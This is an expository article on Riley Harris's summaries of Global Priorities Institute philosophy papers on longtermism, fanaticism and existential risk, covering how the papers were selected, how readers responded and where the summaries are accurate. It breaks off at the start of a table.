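# Riley Harris's summaries of Global Priorities Institute papers

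## The institute, its working papers and why they were summarised

Riley Harris's summaries of Global Priorities Institute papers are plain-language accounts of academic work in moral philosophy and decision theory (the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain). Most came out in 2023 and 2024. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Each summary covers one paper and takes roughly three to six minutes to read. GPI put them on its website and reposted them on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a public discussion site where readers can vote and comment.

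GPI's staff worked in philosophy and economics, and later in psychology. They chose questions that matter to people who want to do as much good as possible and count everyone's good equally. They thought universities had neglected many of these questions, and they wanted other academics to take them up. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page, GPI started with a £2 million grant from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists. By January 2022 it had fifteen full-time researchers.

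### Papers written for other academics

A working paper is a draft that a researcher circulates before or alongside journal publication. The Global Priorities Institute used its series to publish "draft original research articles" by its own people and by outsiders. The most important readers were specialists and journal referees. The institute's January 2022 activity report lists publishing "in prestigious journals" as a near-term goal.

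The prose reflects that readership. David Thorstad's paper "The scope of longtermism" defends a claim anyone can follow, that in most of our decisions the long-run benefits don't outweigh everything else. The abstract describes this as the rarity of "the options needed to vindicate swamping ASL", where ASL stands for axiological strong longtermism. That wording will suit a referee because it identifies exactly which claim is under attack, but someone deciding where to donate will probably stop reading.

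People deciding where to donate were very interested. People in the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, often by giving to global health, farmed animal welfare or the reduction of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summaries of GPI's working papers* describes longtermism as the position that our morally best options are often those with the best long-term consequences. If longtermism is right, a lot of charitable money is going to the wrong causes.

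Most of the arguments rely on expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1-in-100 chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives, which is higher than that of saving five for certain. Harris's summary of "In defence of fanaticism" opens with a donor who has £1,500 and two charities to choose from. One hands out mosquito nets and will very probably save a life with the money. The other wants to build computer simulations of brains so that valuable life can go on indefinitely, and it will almost certainly fail. If success would be valuable enough, though, the second charity has the higher expected value. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that the donor should choose the second charity in cases like this.

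The same arithmetic drives the best-known GPI paper, "The case for strong longtermism" by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Elliott Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2022) takes the reader through it:

- Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would hold 10^17 lives, and a 0.1% chance of it is worth 10^14 lives in expectation.
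- Add the chance of settling space or creating digital minds, and Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.
- They estimate that $250 billion spent on strengthening healthcare systems would cut the risk of extinction in the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. With 10^24 lives at stake, that comes to around 200 million extra lives for each $100.
- The best charities that help people now save about 0.025 lives for each $100.

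On these figures the longtermist option wins by a factor of about eight billion, but almost all of that margin comes from raising the estimate of future lives from 10^14 to 10^24. With 10^14 lives, the pandemic calculation gives about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly worse than the charities that help people now. So even a donor who is not a philosopher has good reason to want to know what the paper says about space settlement, digital minds and acting on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill count the worry about tiny probabilities among the most pressing objections to their view.

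### What GPI wanted from the summaries

In a note above Thornley's text on the EA Forum, GPI said it had begun summarising some working papers to make its research more accessible "to people outside of academic philosophy", such as interested people in the effective altruism community. It also asked for feedback on whether the summaries were useful.

The activity report from three months earlier gives more of the reasoning. GPI's leaders worried that their research could become too "ivory-tower", tied to the concerns of mainstream academia and neglecting people who had to set priorities. Several of GPI's main routes to impact also depended on effective altruists taking up its ideas, and the community was an important source of future staff. So they planned a web resource with "concise and accessible summaries" of the most important working papers, which they would promote to effective altruists.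 This audience was friendly, fairly well informed, and narrower than the phrase "people outside of academic philosophy" suggests.

GPI had been posting its papers to the Forum from its own account for years, mostly as links under the papers' own titles. Summaries of the papers were new in 2022.

Some of the intended readers had wanted summaries for a while, at least on the Forum, where two users posted summaries without being asked. Jack Malde, in *Mini summaries of GPI papers* (2022), argued that many people have neither the time nor the desire to read academic papers, even though the findings bear on what they should do. He thought GPI's new summaries were still too long for many readers and slow to produce, so he wrote much shorter ones. In January 2024, Noah Varley started posting summaries of papers that GPI had not yet summarised, which he collected as *Global Priorities Institute Working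 Paper Summaries*.

### The summaries before Harris

GPI posted seven summaries to the Forum in 2022, and Harris wrote none of them.

Thornley, a philosopher on GPI's staff, wrote the first summary. The Forum post dates from 29 April 2022, but according to the bibliographic record of Thornley's *Summary* (2022), it appeared on GPI's site on 28 March. In October, GPI posted his summary of "The epistemic challenge to longtermism". In that paper, Christian Tarsney asks whether the far future is too hard to predict for longtermism to be true.

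Rhys Southan wrote four of the seven, all on papers that Andreas Mogensen wrote or co-wrote. Southan's summary of "Moral demands and the far future" went up two minutes after Thornley's on 29 April, and his summary of "Staking our future" followed in June. His summaries of "The paralysis argument" and "Do not go gentle" went up four days apart in December. Tomi Francis wrote the remaining summary, of "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", which went up in July.

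Harris's byline first appears on 13 March 2023, when GPI's account posted summaries of "Are we living at the hinge of history?", by MacAskill, and "Longtermist institutional reform", by Tyler John and MacAskill. Harris's name is in the opening lines of the second summary, and a podcast listing on Podchaser credits him with the first.

Harris must have started before that. In an undated Forum comment, posting as rileyharris, he listed papers whose summaries would make good scripts and added that he was "writing these 8 summaries", including the one on the hinge of history. He also recommended the supplementary materials to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published in 2022, so he wrote the comment between the book's publication and March 2023. He may well have been drafting his summaries while GPI was still posting Southan's last two in December.

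Harris joined a series that other people had set up, and at least one of them, Southan, was still writing for it near the end. Harris wrote the summary of "Simulation expectation" in September 2023 and the one on fanaticism in May 2024, but later that month GPI posted Southan's summary of Mogensen's "The weight of suffering".

### Who Harris was

Little is recorded about Harris's job at GPI. A July 2022 profile on the site of Effective Thesis, a programme that helps students choose research topics, describes him as supporting research there, but gives no job title and doesn't mention summaries. The profile accompanies his own account of his thesis, *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*. He had a bachelor's degree in economics and a research master's in philosophy, both from the University of Adelaide.

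Harris's thesis, *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (2021), is close in subject to the papers he later summarised. It is about what someone should do when they don't know which moral theory, or even which rule for making decisions, is right, and when it is worth finding out more before acting. One difficulty is a regress. If you are unsure what to do, you pick a method for deciding under that uncertainty. If you are then unsure about the method, you need a method for choosing methods, and so on. Harris's answer is to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of further thought at each level, and to go up another level only if it looks worthwhile from your current point of view.

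Harris had also summarised his own thesis before he summarised GPI's papers. His Forum post *Key points of my thesis* points readers to a longer summary, which he calls "pretty accessible", though most of the thesis is "quite technical". He told Effective Thesis that he was sceptical whether his own mathematical conditions applied to real decisions, and that he often found it hard to see the direct usefulness of any single piece of theoretical research. His best case for such work was that ethics and decision theory, taken as a whole, seem to have done a lot of good. That caution seems healthy in someone whose job is to present other people's theories to readers looking for practical guidance.

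Harris's summary of "Longtermist institutional reform" opens by naming the paper and the writer, without GPI's 2022 note on accessibility. Harris comes closest to stating his purpose in a reply to a commenter, where he said that the post "has to reflect the content of the paper", so he was glad of comments that added context. On that view, a summariser reports the argument and leaves others to judge it.

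### Where people could read or hear them

The main copy of each summary was on GPI's website. Harris's *Paper summary: Longtermist institutional reform* (2023), a typical Forum copy, appears under two account names, GPI's and his own, and links back to GPI's page. The joint byline gave the text the institute's authority and gave readers a named person to argue with. The two copies had to be kept consistent, and at least once Harris told a reader that the version on GPI's website had been corrected.

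Future Matters Reader, a podcast of articles read aloud, recorded both of the March 2023 summaries. The recordings leave out footnotes and references, according to the episode notes. This matters more for a summary of an academic paper than for a blog post, because a sceptical listener would use the references to check its claims. The link under the hinge-of-history episode leads to the other summary. The podcast's subscribers already followed catastrophic risk closely. Going by the episode list on Podchaser, they got GPI's philosophy alongside the AI company Anthropic's views on AI safety and a Vox article on gain-of-function research (experiments that give viruses new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones).

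A second podcast, the Nonlinear Library, used text-to-speech software to turn posts from the Forum and similar sites into audio. One of its GPI episodes, from December 2023, is a reading of GPI's post about Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Harris did not write that post.

### A separate grant

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $65,000 grant to Harris personally, for a blog "summarizing and communicating ideas related to global priorities research". The grant came under a programme for building the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks. Global priorities research is GPI's own name for its field, but Open Philanthropy's description of the grant does not name the blog or mention GPI or its working papers. The grant is good evidence that a major funder thought Harris's kind of writing worth paying for, but it is no evidence of who paid for the series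 on GPI's site.

### After the closure

When GPI closed in July 2025, it left its website up, with its research agendas and a long list of publications. Eighteen of the listed papers have a link marked "Summary", some to Harris's work and some to other people's. Fourteen of those eighteen are now listed with a journal or book, but the summaries introduce them as GPI working papers. A reader who follows the link from a journal reference may therefore get a summary of an earlier draft.

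## Which papers were chosen

Harris wrote at least eight of the eighteen summaries that GPI's closing page links to.

| Paper | Author | Date of paper | Date of summary | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are we living at the hinge of history? | William MacAskill | 2022 (book chapter) | March 2023 | We probably don't live at the most influential time there will ever be. |
| Longtermist institutional reform | Tyler John and William MacAskill | 2020 | March 2023 | Governments neglect future generations, and new institutions could change that. |
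| When should an effective altruist donate? | William MacAskill | 2019 | July 2023 | Donors have several things to weigh before deciding whether to give now or later. |
| High risk, low reward | David Thorstad | 2023 (journal) | September 2023 | High existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. |
| Simulation expectation | Teruji Thomas | 2021 | September 2023 | We are much more likely to live in a computer simulation than outside one. |
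| The scope of longtermism | David Thorstad | 2021 | December 2023 | In most decisions, long-term benefits don't outweigh everything else. |
| In defence of fanaticism | Hayden Wilkinson | By January 2021 | May 2024 | A tiny chance of enormous value can be better than a near-certain modest good. |
| Against the singularity hypothesis | David Thorstad | 2024 (journal) | May 2024 | The case for expecting AI to improve itself rapidly far beyond human intelligence is weak. |

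Southan wrote five of the other ten, Thornley two and Francis one. The remaining two have no known author, because GPI's index of summaries names who wrote each paper but not who summarised it. One covers Bales's "Will AI avoid exploitation?", which rejects a simple argument that advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility. The other covers Mogensen's "Doomsday rings twice", which is about what our apparent importance in history is evidence for. Harris is the most likely author of that summary, because he said in 2022 that he was writing it.

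### MacAskill and Thorstad

The philosopher MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, wrote or co-wrote three of the eight papers. Thorstad, a philosopher who is critical of longtermism, wrote another three.

"Longtermist institutional reform" shows what an advocate wants done. John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber us by thousands or millions to one, and yet governments rarely look past the next election. Harris's summary gives three causes. Politicians may not care about the distant future, they may not know how their policies will affect it, and even those who care and know may lose votes by acting on it. John and MacAskill recommend four reforms:

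- Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. They would hire without input from politicians, and the government would have to read and answer their advice.
- A permanent citizens' assembly would speak for future generations. Its members would be a random sample of the population, serving for perhaps two years, and they would set their own agenda.
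- Posterity impact statements would estimate what each new law will do to future people, much as environmental impact statements do now. Voters could punish bad results, or the law could make the government buy insurance for its riskier policies.
- An upper house would represent future generations, and laws would have to pass both houses. Its members would be fairly young, and decades later they would get a pension whose size depended on how well their cohort had served future people.

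Harris offers more evidence for the citizens' assembly than for any other reform in the summary, but the three studies cited are about deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people discuss an issue and then give their opinions. A permanent assembly is a much bigger step. The pension idea is clever, but it can only reward members for how things went over a few decades, and John and MacAskill are worried about centuries and millennia.

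All four reforms also need someone to judge a policy's long-run effects, and Thorstad doubts that we can usually do this. Philosophers first developed longtermism for donors willing to support any cause. In "The scope of longtermism", Thorstad objects to extending it to most of the decisions people face, but does not claim that it is false everywhere. Harris's summary sets out three reasons for this objection.

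Harris calls the first one "rapid diminution". The further ahead we look, the less likely it is that an action still has an effect, but the more people it could affect if it does. How much the distant future matters depends on which of these changes faster. Suppose the chance that an effect survives halves every century, while the number of people it would reach grows by 10%. Each century then adds 55% as much expected value as the one before, and the entire future is worth only a little over twice the first century. If the number of people tripled every century instead, each century would add one and a half times as much as the last, and the distant future would soon dominate. Thorstad thinks the real world is usually more like the first case. His most striking evidence comes from Japanese and Vietnamese cities, where researchers found no effect of wartime bombing on population, poverty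 or consumption half a century later. Some studies point the other way, including one that links the African slave trade to lower social trust today. Thorstad replies that such cases are few, that some have other explanations, and that the events usually had huge short-term effects too.

The next reason is "washing out". An action that could make the far future much better could usually also make it much worse, and if we can't tell which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel in expectation. Nobody has a track record of predicting things centuries ahead, and our record over twenty or thirty years is poor. Thorstad adds that even when the evidence we have slightly favours an action, it is only a small part of the total, and the rest might point to disaster. This is a strong argument against posterity impact statements, at least those meant to cover more than the next few decades.

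"Option unawareness" is the last of the three. The action with the best long-term effects may never occur to us, or we may not recognise it as the best if it does. Longtermism could then be true of all the options open to us but false of the ones we consider.

Thorstad allows exceptions, such as the Space Guard programme, which searched for large asteroids on course for Earth. It qualifies because preventing extinction clearly improves the long-run future, astronomers can predict orbits very far ahead, and people thought to look. A donor can therefore accept everything in the paper and still fund asteroid detection.

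Harris's three reasons don't quite match the structure of the 2021 abstract, which appears in the Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. Thorstad gives two arguments there for his rarity claim and then uses it to raise two challenges. One is option unawareness. Harris leaves out the other, which is that longtermism often fails within a single cause area. That omission matters to a charity worker who has already chosen, say, global health and wants to know whether longtermism should change which projects she picks.

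Harris's list leans further against longtermism than a count of authors suggests. All three of Thorstad's papers attack something that many longtermists rely on. Of MacAskill's three, only "Longtermist institutional reform" argues for acting on longtermism. His hinge-of-history paper argues against a claim that would make action now especially urgent, and his paper on donating is about timing. Wilkinson's paper does help longtermists, because Greaves and MacAskill cite it against one of the strongest objections to their view, as Varley points out. "Simulation expectation" (Thomas, 2021) is about whether our world is a simulation and takes no side on longtermism. Someone who read only Harris's summaries would probably understand the case against longtermism better than the case for it. Thornley had already summarised the main defence, "The case for strong longtermism", in 2022.

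### What Harris planned in 2022

The even split between MacAskill and Thorstad was probably an accident. Harris listed the eight summaries he was writing in a comment on 13 October 2022, under Writer's *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (2022). In that post, the person behind a YouTube channel offered $5,000 for video scripts on longtermist topics and $500 for suggestions of existing work.

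Two of the eight papers on that list were by MacAskill, two by Thomas and only one by Thorstad, "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils", which makes the same argument as "High risk, low reward". If we treat those two as one paper, five of the eight planned summaries came out under Harris's name, and the summary of "Doomsday rings twice" may be a sixth. GPI's site has no summary of the other two, "The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term" and "Moral uncertainty about population axiology".

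Harris later summarized "When should an effective altruist donate?", "The scope of longtermism" and "Against the singularity hypothesis". Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, wrote two of these three, so his share of the series grew. The reason is not on record. GPI may have wanted to show that it published critics of longtermism, or Thorstad's papers may have been easier to explain or more interesting to Harris.

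### How GPI selected papers

GPI does not seem to have published any rule for choosing papers. In a January 2022 update, it said it planned to summarise the "most important" ones but didn't say how it would identify them, so somebody presumably used their own judgement. In the same update, GPI admitted that it had no agreed measures of progress and was using counts of papers instead, "without regard to the quality or mission-importance of the paper in question".

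GPI stated one restriction in its index, which describes the collection as covering "some working papers written by GPI researchers". All eighteen papers have at least one author whom the closing page marks as GPI staff. The restriction excluded a good deal of work, since outside authors contributed eight papers to the series in the year before the January 2022 update alone.

The choice of subjects is more lopsided, and GPI never explained it. The closing page lists about a hundred works in philosophy, more than forty in economics and around twenty in psychology, but all eighteen summaries are of philosophy papers. The lack of psychology summaries is easy to explain, since most of the psychology papers date from 2024 or 2025 and GPI posted its last summary in May 2024. The lack of economics summaries is harder to explain. GPI hired its first full-time economics postdocs only in autumn 2020,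 so there were fewer papers to choose from at the start, but by 2023 there were some very relevant ones. In July 2023, GPI posted the abstract of a paper by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who ask whether reducing existential risk is uniquely cost-effective and answer that it isn't in standard population models. Nine minutes later, according to the timestamps on the EA Forum, GPI posted Harris's summary of "When should an effective altruist donate?". Alexandrie and Eden's paper never got a summary, although it bears on the same question as "High risk, low reward". Perhaps GPI's summarisers were mostly philosophers and kept to their own field, but that explanation fits Harris less well than the others, because he also had a degree in economics.

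Within philosophy, Harris covered more subjects than Southan. The closing page lists all five of Southan's papers under ethics and future generations, while Harris's eight fall under five headings and include the only ones summarised in political philosophy and digital minds. But Harris published no summaries of papers on moral uncertainty, the subject closest to his thesis, even though there were several to choose from and one was on his 2022 list. His research interests therefore can't be the only explanation for his choices.

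Many of the papers were also old. At least five of the eight had been out for about two years or more when Harris's summary appeared, and "When should an effective altruist donate?" had been out for almost four. A reader of the summary of "The scope of longtermism" asked why GPI was covering a 2021 paper in December 2023, and nobody answered in the thread. A backlog explains part of the delay. Harris was already writing about "In defence of fanaticism" in October 2022, and the summary came out nineteen months later. But "The scope of longtermism" wasn't on Harris's 2022 list, so its delay must have had another cause.

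The age of a philosophical argument matters little unless other philosophers have since replied to it. GPI posted the abstract of Mogensen's "The hinge of history hypothesis: reply to MacAskill" five months after Harris's summary of MacAskill's paper, but it never summarised the reply.

### Noah Varley's sequence

Varley's sequence on the papers GPI hadn't summarised had nine posts, all from the first half of 2024. As far as he knew, nobody else had summarised those papers either.

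Harris began in January with two papers on opposite sides of the same question, Wilkinson's "In defence of fanaticism" and, ten days later, Tarsney's "Against anti-fanaticism". He also covered Mogensen's "Maximal cluelessness", Petra Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, and Emma Curran's on longtermism and catastrophic risk. Two more were by Thorstad, "Against the singularity hypothesis" and "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk". The last two were a paper by Mehmood and colleagues on training people in effective altruism and one by Philippe Colo on communication failure and the tragedy of the commons.

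Four of these nine papers had no GPI staff among their authors, and GPI's closing page lists the work of Mehmood and Colo under economics. Varley therefore covered both groups missing from GPI's own summaries.

The two series overlap on "In defence of fanaticism" and "Against the singularity hypothesis". Varley posted his piece on fanaticism on 15 January 2024, almost four months before GPI posted Harris's version, and his piece on the singularity hypothesis on 27 March, eight weeks before Harris's. His description of the sequence was therefore correct about both papers when he wrote about them, but it went out of date in May, when GPI posted Harris's versions.

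Harris announced his fanaticism summary fifteen months before Varley's came out, so he can't have got the idea from Varley. But he announced it in a comment under a video-script contest, where Varley had little reason to look. If GPI had published a list of the summaries it was working on, Varley could instead have summarized two of the eighty or so philosophy papers that still have no summary.

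## How a technical paper became a short text

Harris wrote to a regular plan, and his summary of "High risk, low reward" is typical. The opening line names the paper, Thorstad, and Harris himself. Harris then starts with an idea many readers will know, that preventing human extinction matters far more than tackling poverty or racial injustice. A few sentences later he gives Thorstad's thesis, that preventing extinction is important but not overwhelmingly so. Each argument gets a heading and a paragraph or two. The last paragraph starts with "Thorstad concludes", and seven footnotes hold figures, examples and caveats.

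Some openings are more concrete. Harris begins "Simulation expectation" with future people running millions of simulations of the 21st century, and he puts a growing one-dollar investment in the first paragraph of his hinge-of-history summary. His endings are less consistent. The last paragraph on the hinge of history begins "Overall, we probably do not live at the 'hinge of history'" without naming MacAskill, so a hurried reader could take that for the institute's position.

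The EA Forum lists Harris's *Hinge of history* summary as a five-minute read. MacAskill's chapter fills 27 pages, and the longest papers run to about 40. Each summary takes three to six minutes to read, so Harris has to cut most of the argument, and he puts some of what remains only in footnotes. For example, Thorstad spends several pages on the hope that humanity will become wise enough to protect itself. In the main text, Harris says only that Thorstad considers two versions of this idea and finds neither compelling. He gives the reasons in a footnote, and one of them is hard to follow: coordination between countries won't lower the risk enough, because some countries already contain 15% of the world's population.

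Thorstad (2023) supplies the missing step in *High risk, low reward*. If a government that looks after 5% of humanity started looking after everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. Thorstad thinks the drop in risk that longtermists need is far too big for that to explain.

### Malde's shorter versions

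Jack Malde wrote even shorter summaries. His *Mini summaries of GPI papers*, posted on 2 November 2022, covers five papers and takes about six minutes to read. Each entry has a "bottom line" of one to three sentences, for readers he calls "extra lazy / time poor", followed by three to six bullet points. For two of the papers, he drew on summaries GPI had already published.

Malde's versions are shorter, but I doubt they are easier to read. In the first two bullets on "The epistemic challenge to longtermism", a reader has to learn the terms "persistent-difference strategies" and "exogenous nullifying events", each with its own abbreviation. Malde calls the expected number of future lives "vast" in the summary of "The case for strong longtermism", while Thornley's longer summary gives it as 10^24. Harris usually uses more words for each argument, but he uses few abbreviations and keeps more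 of the numbers.

Several people wanted something shorter than a paper. One commenter, michel, wanted to read GPI's work but had never read any of the papers because they looked "big and academic". Thornley and rossaokod both asked Malde for more mini summaries, and rossaokod offered to put Malde in touch with Sven, the organiser of GPI's own series. The Forum later automated summarising. A program called SummaryBot posted a one-sentence version with six key points under Harris's summary of "High risk, low reward", and Harris replied "+1".

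### The missing formula in "High risk, low reward"

In that summary, Harris writes, without showing a calculation, that cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% has exactly the same value on Thorstad's simplest model as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Most people would expect the bigger cut to be worth more.

Thorstad takes the model from the philosopher Toby Ord. It assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Now suppose we can change the risk in this century only, to d. We survive this century with probability 1 − d, this century and the next with probability (1 − d)(1 − r), and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

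v(1 − d) × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − d)/r,

because the series in square brackets adds up to 1/r. The rest is arithmetic:

| Change in risk | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10%, this century only | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 2% to 1%, this century only | 49v | 49.5v | 0.5v |
| 20% to 19%, this century only | 4v | 4.05v | 0.05v |
| 20% to 10%, in every century | 4v | 9v | 5v |
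| 2% to 1%, in every century | 49v | 99v | 50v |

So Harris's sentence is correct. The cut from 20% to 10% is ten times as large in percentage points, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long, and the two effects cancel exactly. More generally, if v is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv, whatever the initial risk. Even removing the risk completely gains only v.

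A Forum reader, Jonas Hallgren, didn't see how this could be right. If expected value is probability times utility, he asked, shouldn't going from 20% to 10% have ten times the impact of going from 2% to 1%? Harris answered about an hour later that high risk also lowers the value of the future, because the risk will be 20% again next century and the century after that. Two hours later, another commenter, titotal, added the formula and the first two gains in the table. (He wrote "20% to 10%" in both cases, but his second set of figures is for 2% to 1%.) The next morning Hallgren replied that it made sense.

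I think Harris was right to keep the algebra out of the main text. He had already explained the result in words when he introduced the model: if the risk is high, the future is probably short, and if it is low, halving it removes very little risk. Most readers will find that easier than a geometric series. But he should have kept the model's assumptions. He never says that the risk returns to its old level next century, and without that assumption Hallgren's objection is reasonable, because a permanent cut from 20% to 10% would be worth ten times as much as a one-century cut.

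Thorstad handled this better in his own short version, *Guest Post*, written for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. He also keeps formulas out of the main text, but he states the assumptions and the result fv in end notes. Harris already used footnotes for harder material, so he could have done the same without losing readers.

Hallgren's question is also close to an objection that Thorstad discusses and Harris leaves out. The objection is that halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, so we should compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. But that comparison weakens the position of people who think the risk is high, because a cut from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while a cut from 2% to 1% gains ten times as much.

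Instead of making this comparison, Harris lists "higher risk" as one of Thorstad's modifications to the model. It isn't really one, since the model already works for any level of risk. Harris also says there that permanently reducing risk to a particular level is about equally valuable wherever you start. This is roughly true if you start far above the target, but reducing risk to 1% gains 95v if you start at 20% and only 50v if you start at 2%.

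Some of Thorstad's most persuasive numbers are missing too. Suppose the first century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% and 5v if it is 2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5v and 495v. Harris gives only the figures for 20% risk, in a footnote. If he had included those for 2% as well, readers could have easily seen why Thorstad thinks the case for reducing risk is strongest when risk is low.

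### How short a time of perils?

A more serious problem is Harris's account of the time of perils, a hypothesis that could preserve the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. He describes it as a short period of high risk, "less than 50 centuries", followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. In Thorstad's paper, 50 centuries and 1% are roughly the values at which the hypothesis can no longer support that claim.

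Thorstad calculates how much shorter the period has to be. With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and 0.4v if it lasts twenty. At 50 centuries it is worth 0.1v, even if the later risk is only 0.01%. (The text of his penultimate draft gives 160 centuries of value for the two-century case, but his table and formula both give 16.) Growth in the value of each century would raise these figures. Harris makes such growth part of the hypothesis, whereas Thorstad defines the hypothesis by the level of risk alone and mentions growth as an addition.

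Thorstad uses an example to explain all this without mathematics. If you have a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if you survive, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If you have a 20% chance of dying every day this year, you almost certainly won't survive, and you would do better to enjoy the time you have. The example would have suited Harris's readers well, but Thorstad credits it to an anonymous referee, so it may not have been in the draft Harris worked from.

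Harris is more reliable on the arguments for the hypothesis, apart from one about AI, which Thorstad set aside and readers later argued over. He clearly explains the economist's version, in which societies accept more risk while they are getting rich, then spend more on safety once they are rich. He also keeps all of Thorstad's main doubts about it. He gives the right reason for scepticism about the argument from settling other planets but leaves out the figures that make it convincing. Ord puts this century's risk from natural causes such as asteroids at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6, so protection against natural disasters would hardly change the total.

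### Long odds in "Are we living at the hinge of history?"

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) asks whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 becomes about $17,300 in 200 years, so Harris's figure of $17,000 is fine. Harris leaves out a smaller figure that MacAskill also gives. If a fund grows one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of the economy rises only about sevenfold over the same period. That seems a better guide to how much the money could achieve in a much richer world.

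Investing would still be a mistake if we had unusually good opportunities now. MacAskill calls a time influential if spending a given amount directly, rather than investing it, does a lot of expected good. His version of the hinge of history claim is that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

His base rate argument starts from how many people there might be. A billion people per century for a billion years makes 10^16 people on Earth. If people also settled 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars in the same way, there would be 10^24. If, before looking at any evidence, we treat ourselves as a random draw from all those people, our chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 10^18. Harris reports this correctly.

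Harris then gets a smaller example wrong, writing that "even if there were only" a hundred million people to come, our starting probability would be 1 in 100 million. MacAskill's figure is a hundred trillion. With a hundred million, which is fewer than are born in a year, the chance of being among the top million would be 1 in 100, and MacAskill's argument would have very little force.

MacAskill next asks how much evidence it would take to raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10. He measures evidence by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds, so this increase takes a factor of roughly 10 million. A randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a factor of about 3 under reasonable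 assumptions. Harris therefore says we would need evidence about 3 million times as strong as one such trial.

The comparison is MacAskill's own. Harris repeats it accurately and avoids a mistake in the original, where a footnote defines the Bayes factor as the odds after seeing the evidence. But the comparison is misleading in both texts, because it makes it sound as if we would need millions of trials. Fifteen would be enough, since the Bayes factors of independent trials multiply and 3^15 is about 14 million. Even starting from 1 in 10^18, 36 trials would be enough.

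MacAskill's conclusion may still hold, since the evidence that we live at the hinge of history consists of informal arguments that aren't independent of each other, rather than fifteen independent trials. But his case now depends on how good those arguments are, and the huge ratio no longer settles much by itself.

Harris also omits a better point of MacAskill's. If you deal out a shuffled pack of cards, the exact order you see had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but you are right to believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim is like the perfect order. If we conclude that we are among the most influential people ever, the more likely explanation is that we have reasoned badly. We notice present events more than future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to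 exaggerate it. This is why a low starting probability should count against the claim, even though it doesn't count against an ordinary deal of cards.

The starting probability is also open to dispute. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that people who believe in the hinge usually think we might soon go extinct, so MacAskill shouldn't build a huge future population into the claim. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, our chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1 in 10^18. Harris says that the vast numbers depend on humanity surviving, but he leaves the astronomical population out of his definition of the claim, so his readers can't tell that MacAskill chose to include it.

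### A trend, and two sentences that seemed to clash

MacAskill's inductive argument does not depend on such numbers. People have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more and have better opportunities. We should expect this to continue, so the people we could pass our money to will probably be more influential than we are. Harris illustrates the argument with a rich, well-educated altruist in Europe in 1600, who knew nothing about most existential risks and could have done nothing about them. This altruist would probably also have thought slavery natural, and might have used any extra knowledge to promote terrible values.

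The example is vivid and very favourable. MacAskill also compares us with people in 1920 and 1970, where he admits the case is less clear-cut, but Harris leaves those dates out. Mogensen objects that MacAskill mostly compares earlier people with us and gives little evidence that influence was already rising before our time. He also notes that bad moral beliefs affect what people would choose to do, while MacAskill defines influence by what they could do. The definition has remained a problem. In *Survey Article*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) assessed six definitions of the hinge of history, proposed another, and found that none fully met their three criteria.

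Harris then explains that MacAskill thinks our time might still be special because we live on a single planet and the economy is growing too fast to continue like this for long. A Forum reader asked how Harris could write that these arguments "provide evidence that our time may be the most influential" after saying near the start that MacAskill does not think the hinge of history claim is true. The reply was that the evidence supports the claim, but not strongly enough to outweigh the arguments against it.

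That reply is correct, as the Bayes factor shows. If you start with a probability of 1 in 100 million and find very strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of 1,000, the probability rises to about 1 in 100,000, so the claim is still almost certainly false. Harris had explained the Bayes factor only in a footnote, and only to justify the comparison with a trial.

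## How readers and authors responded

Most of the recorded response to Harris's summaries is on the EA Forum, where readers vote posts up or down. The Forum calls the net score karma and gives more weight to established users' votes. The figures below come from the posts themselves and from the Forum's list of posts about GPI. Each pair gives karma, then the number of comments, a few of which are by bots.

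| Paper | Harris's summary | GPI's post of the abstract | Another Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
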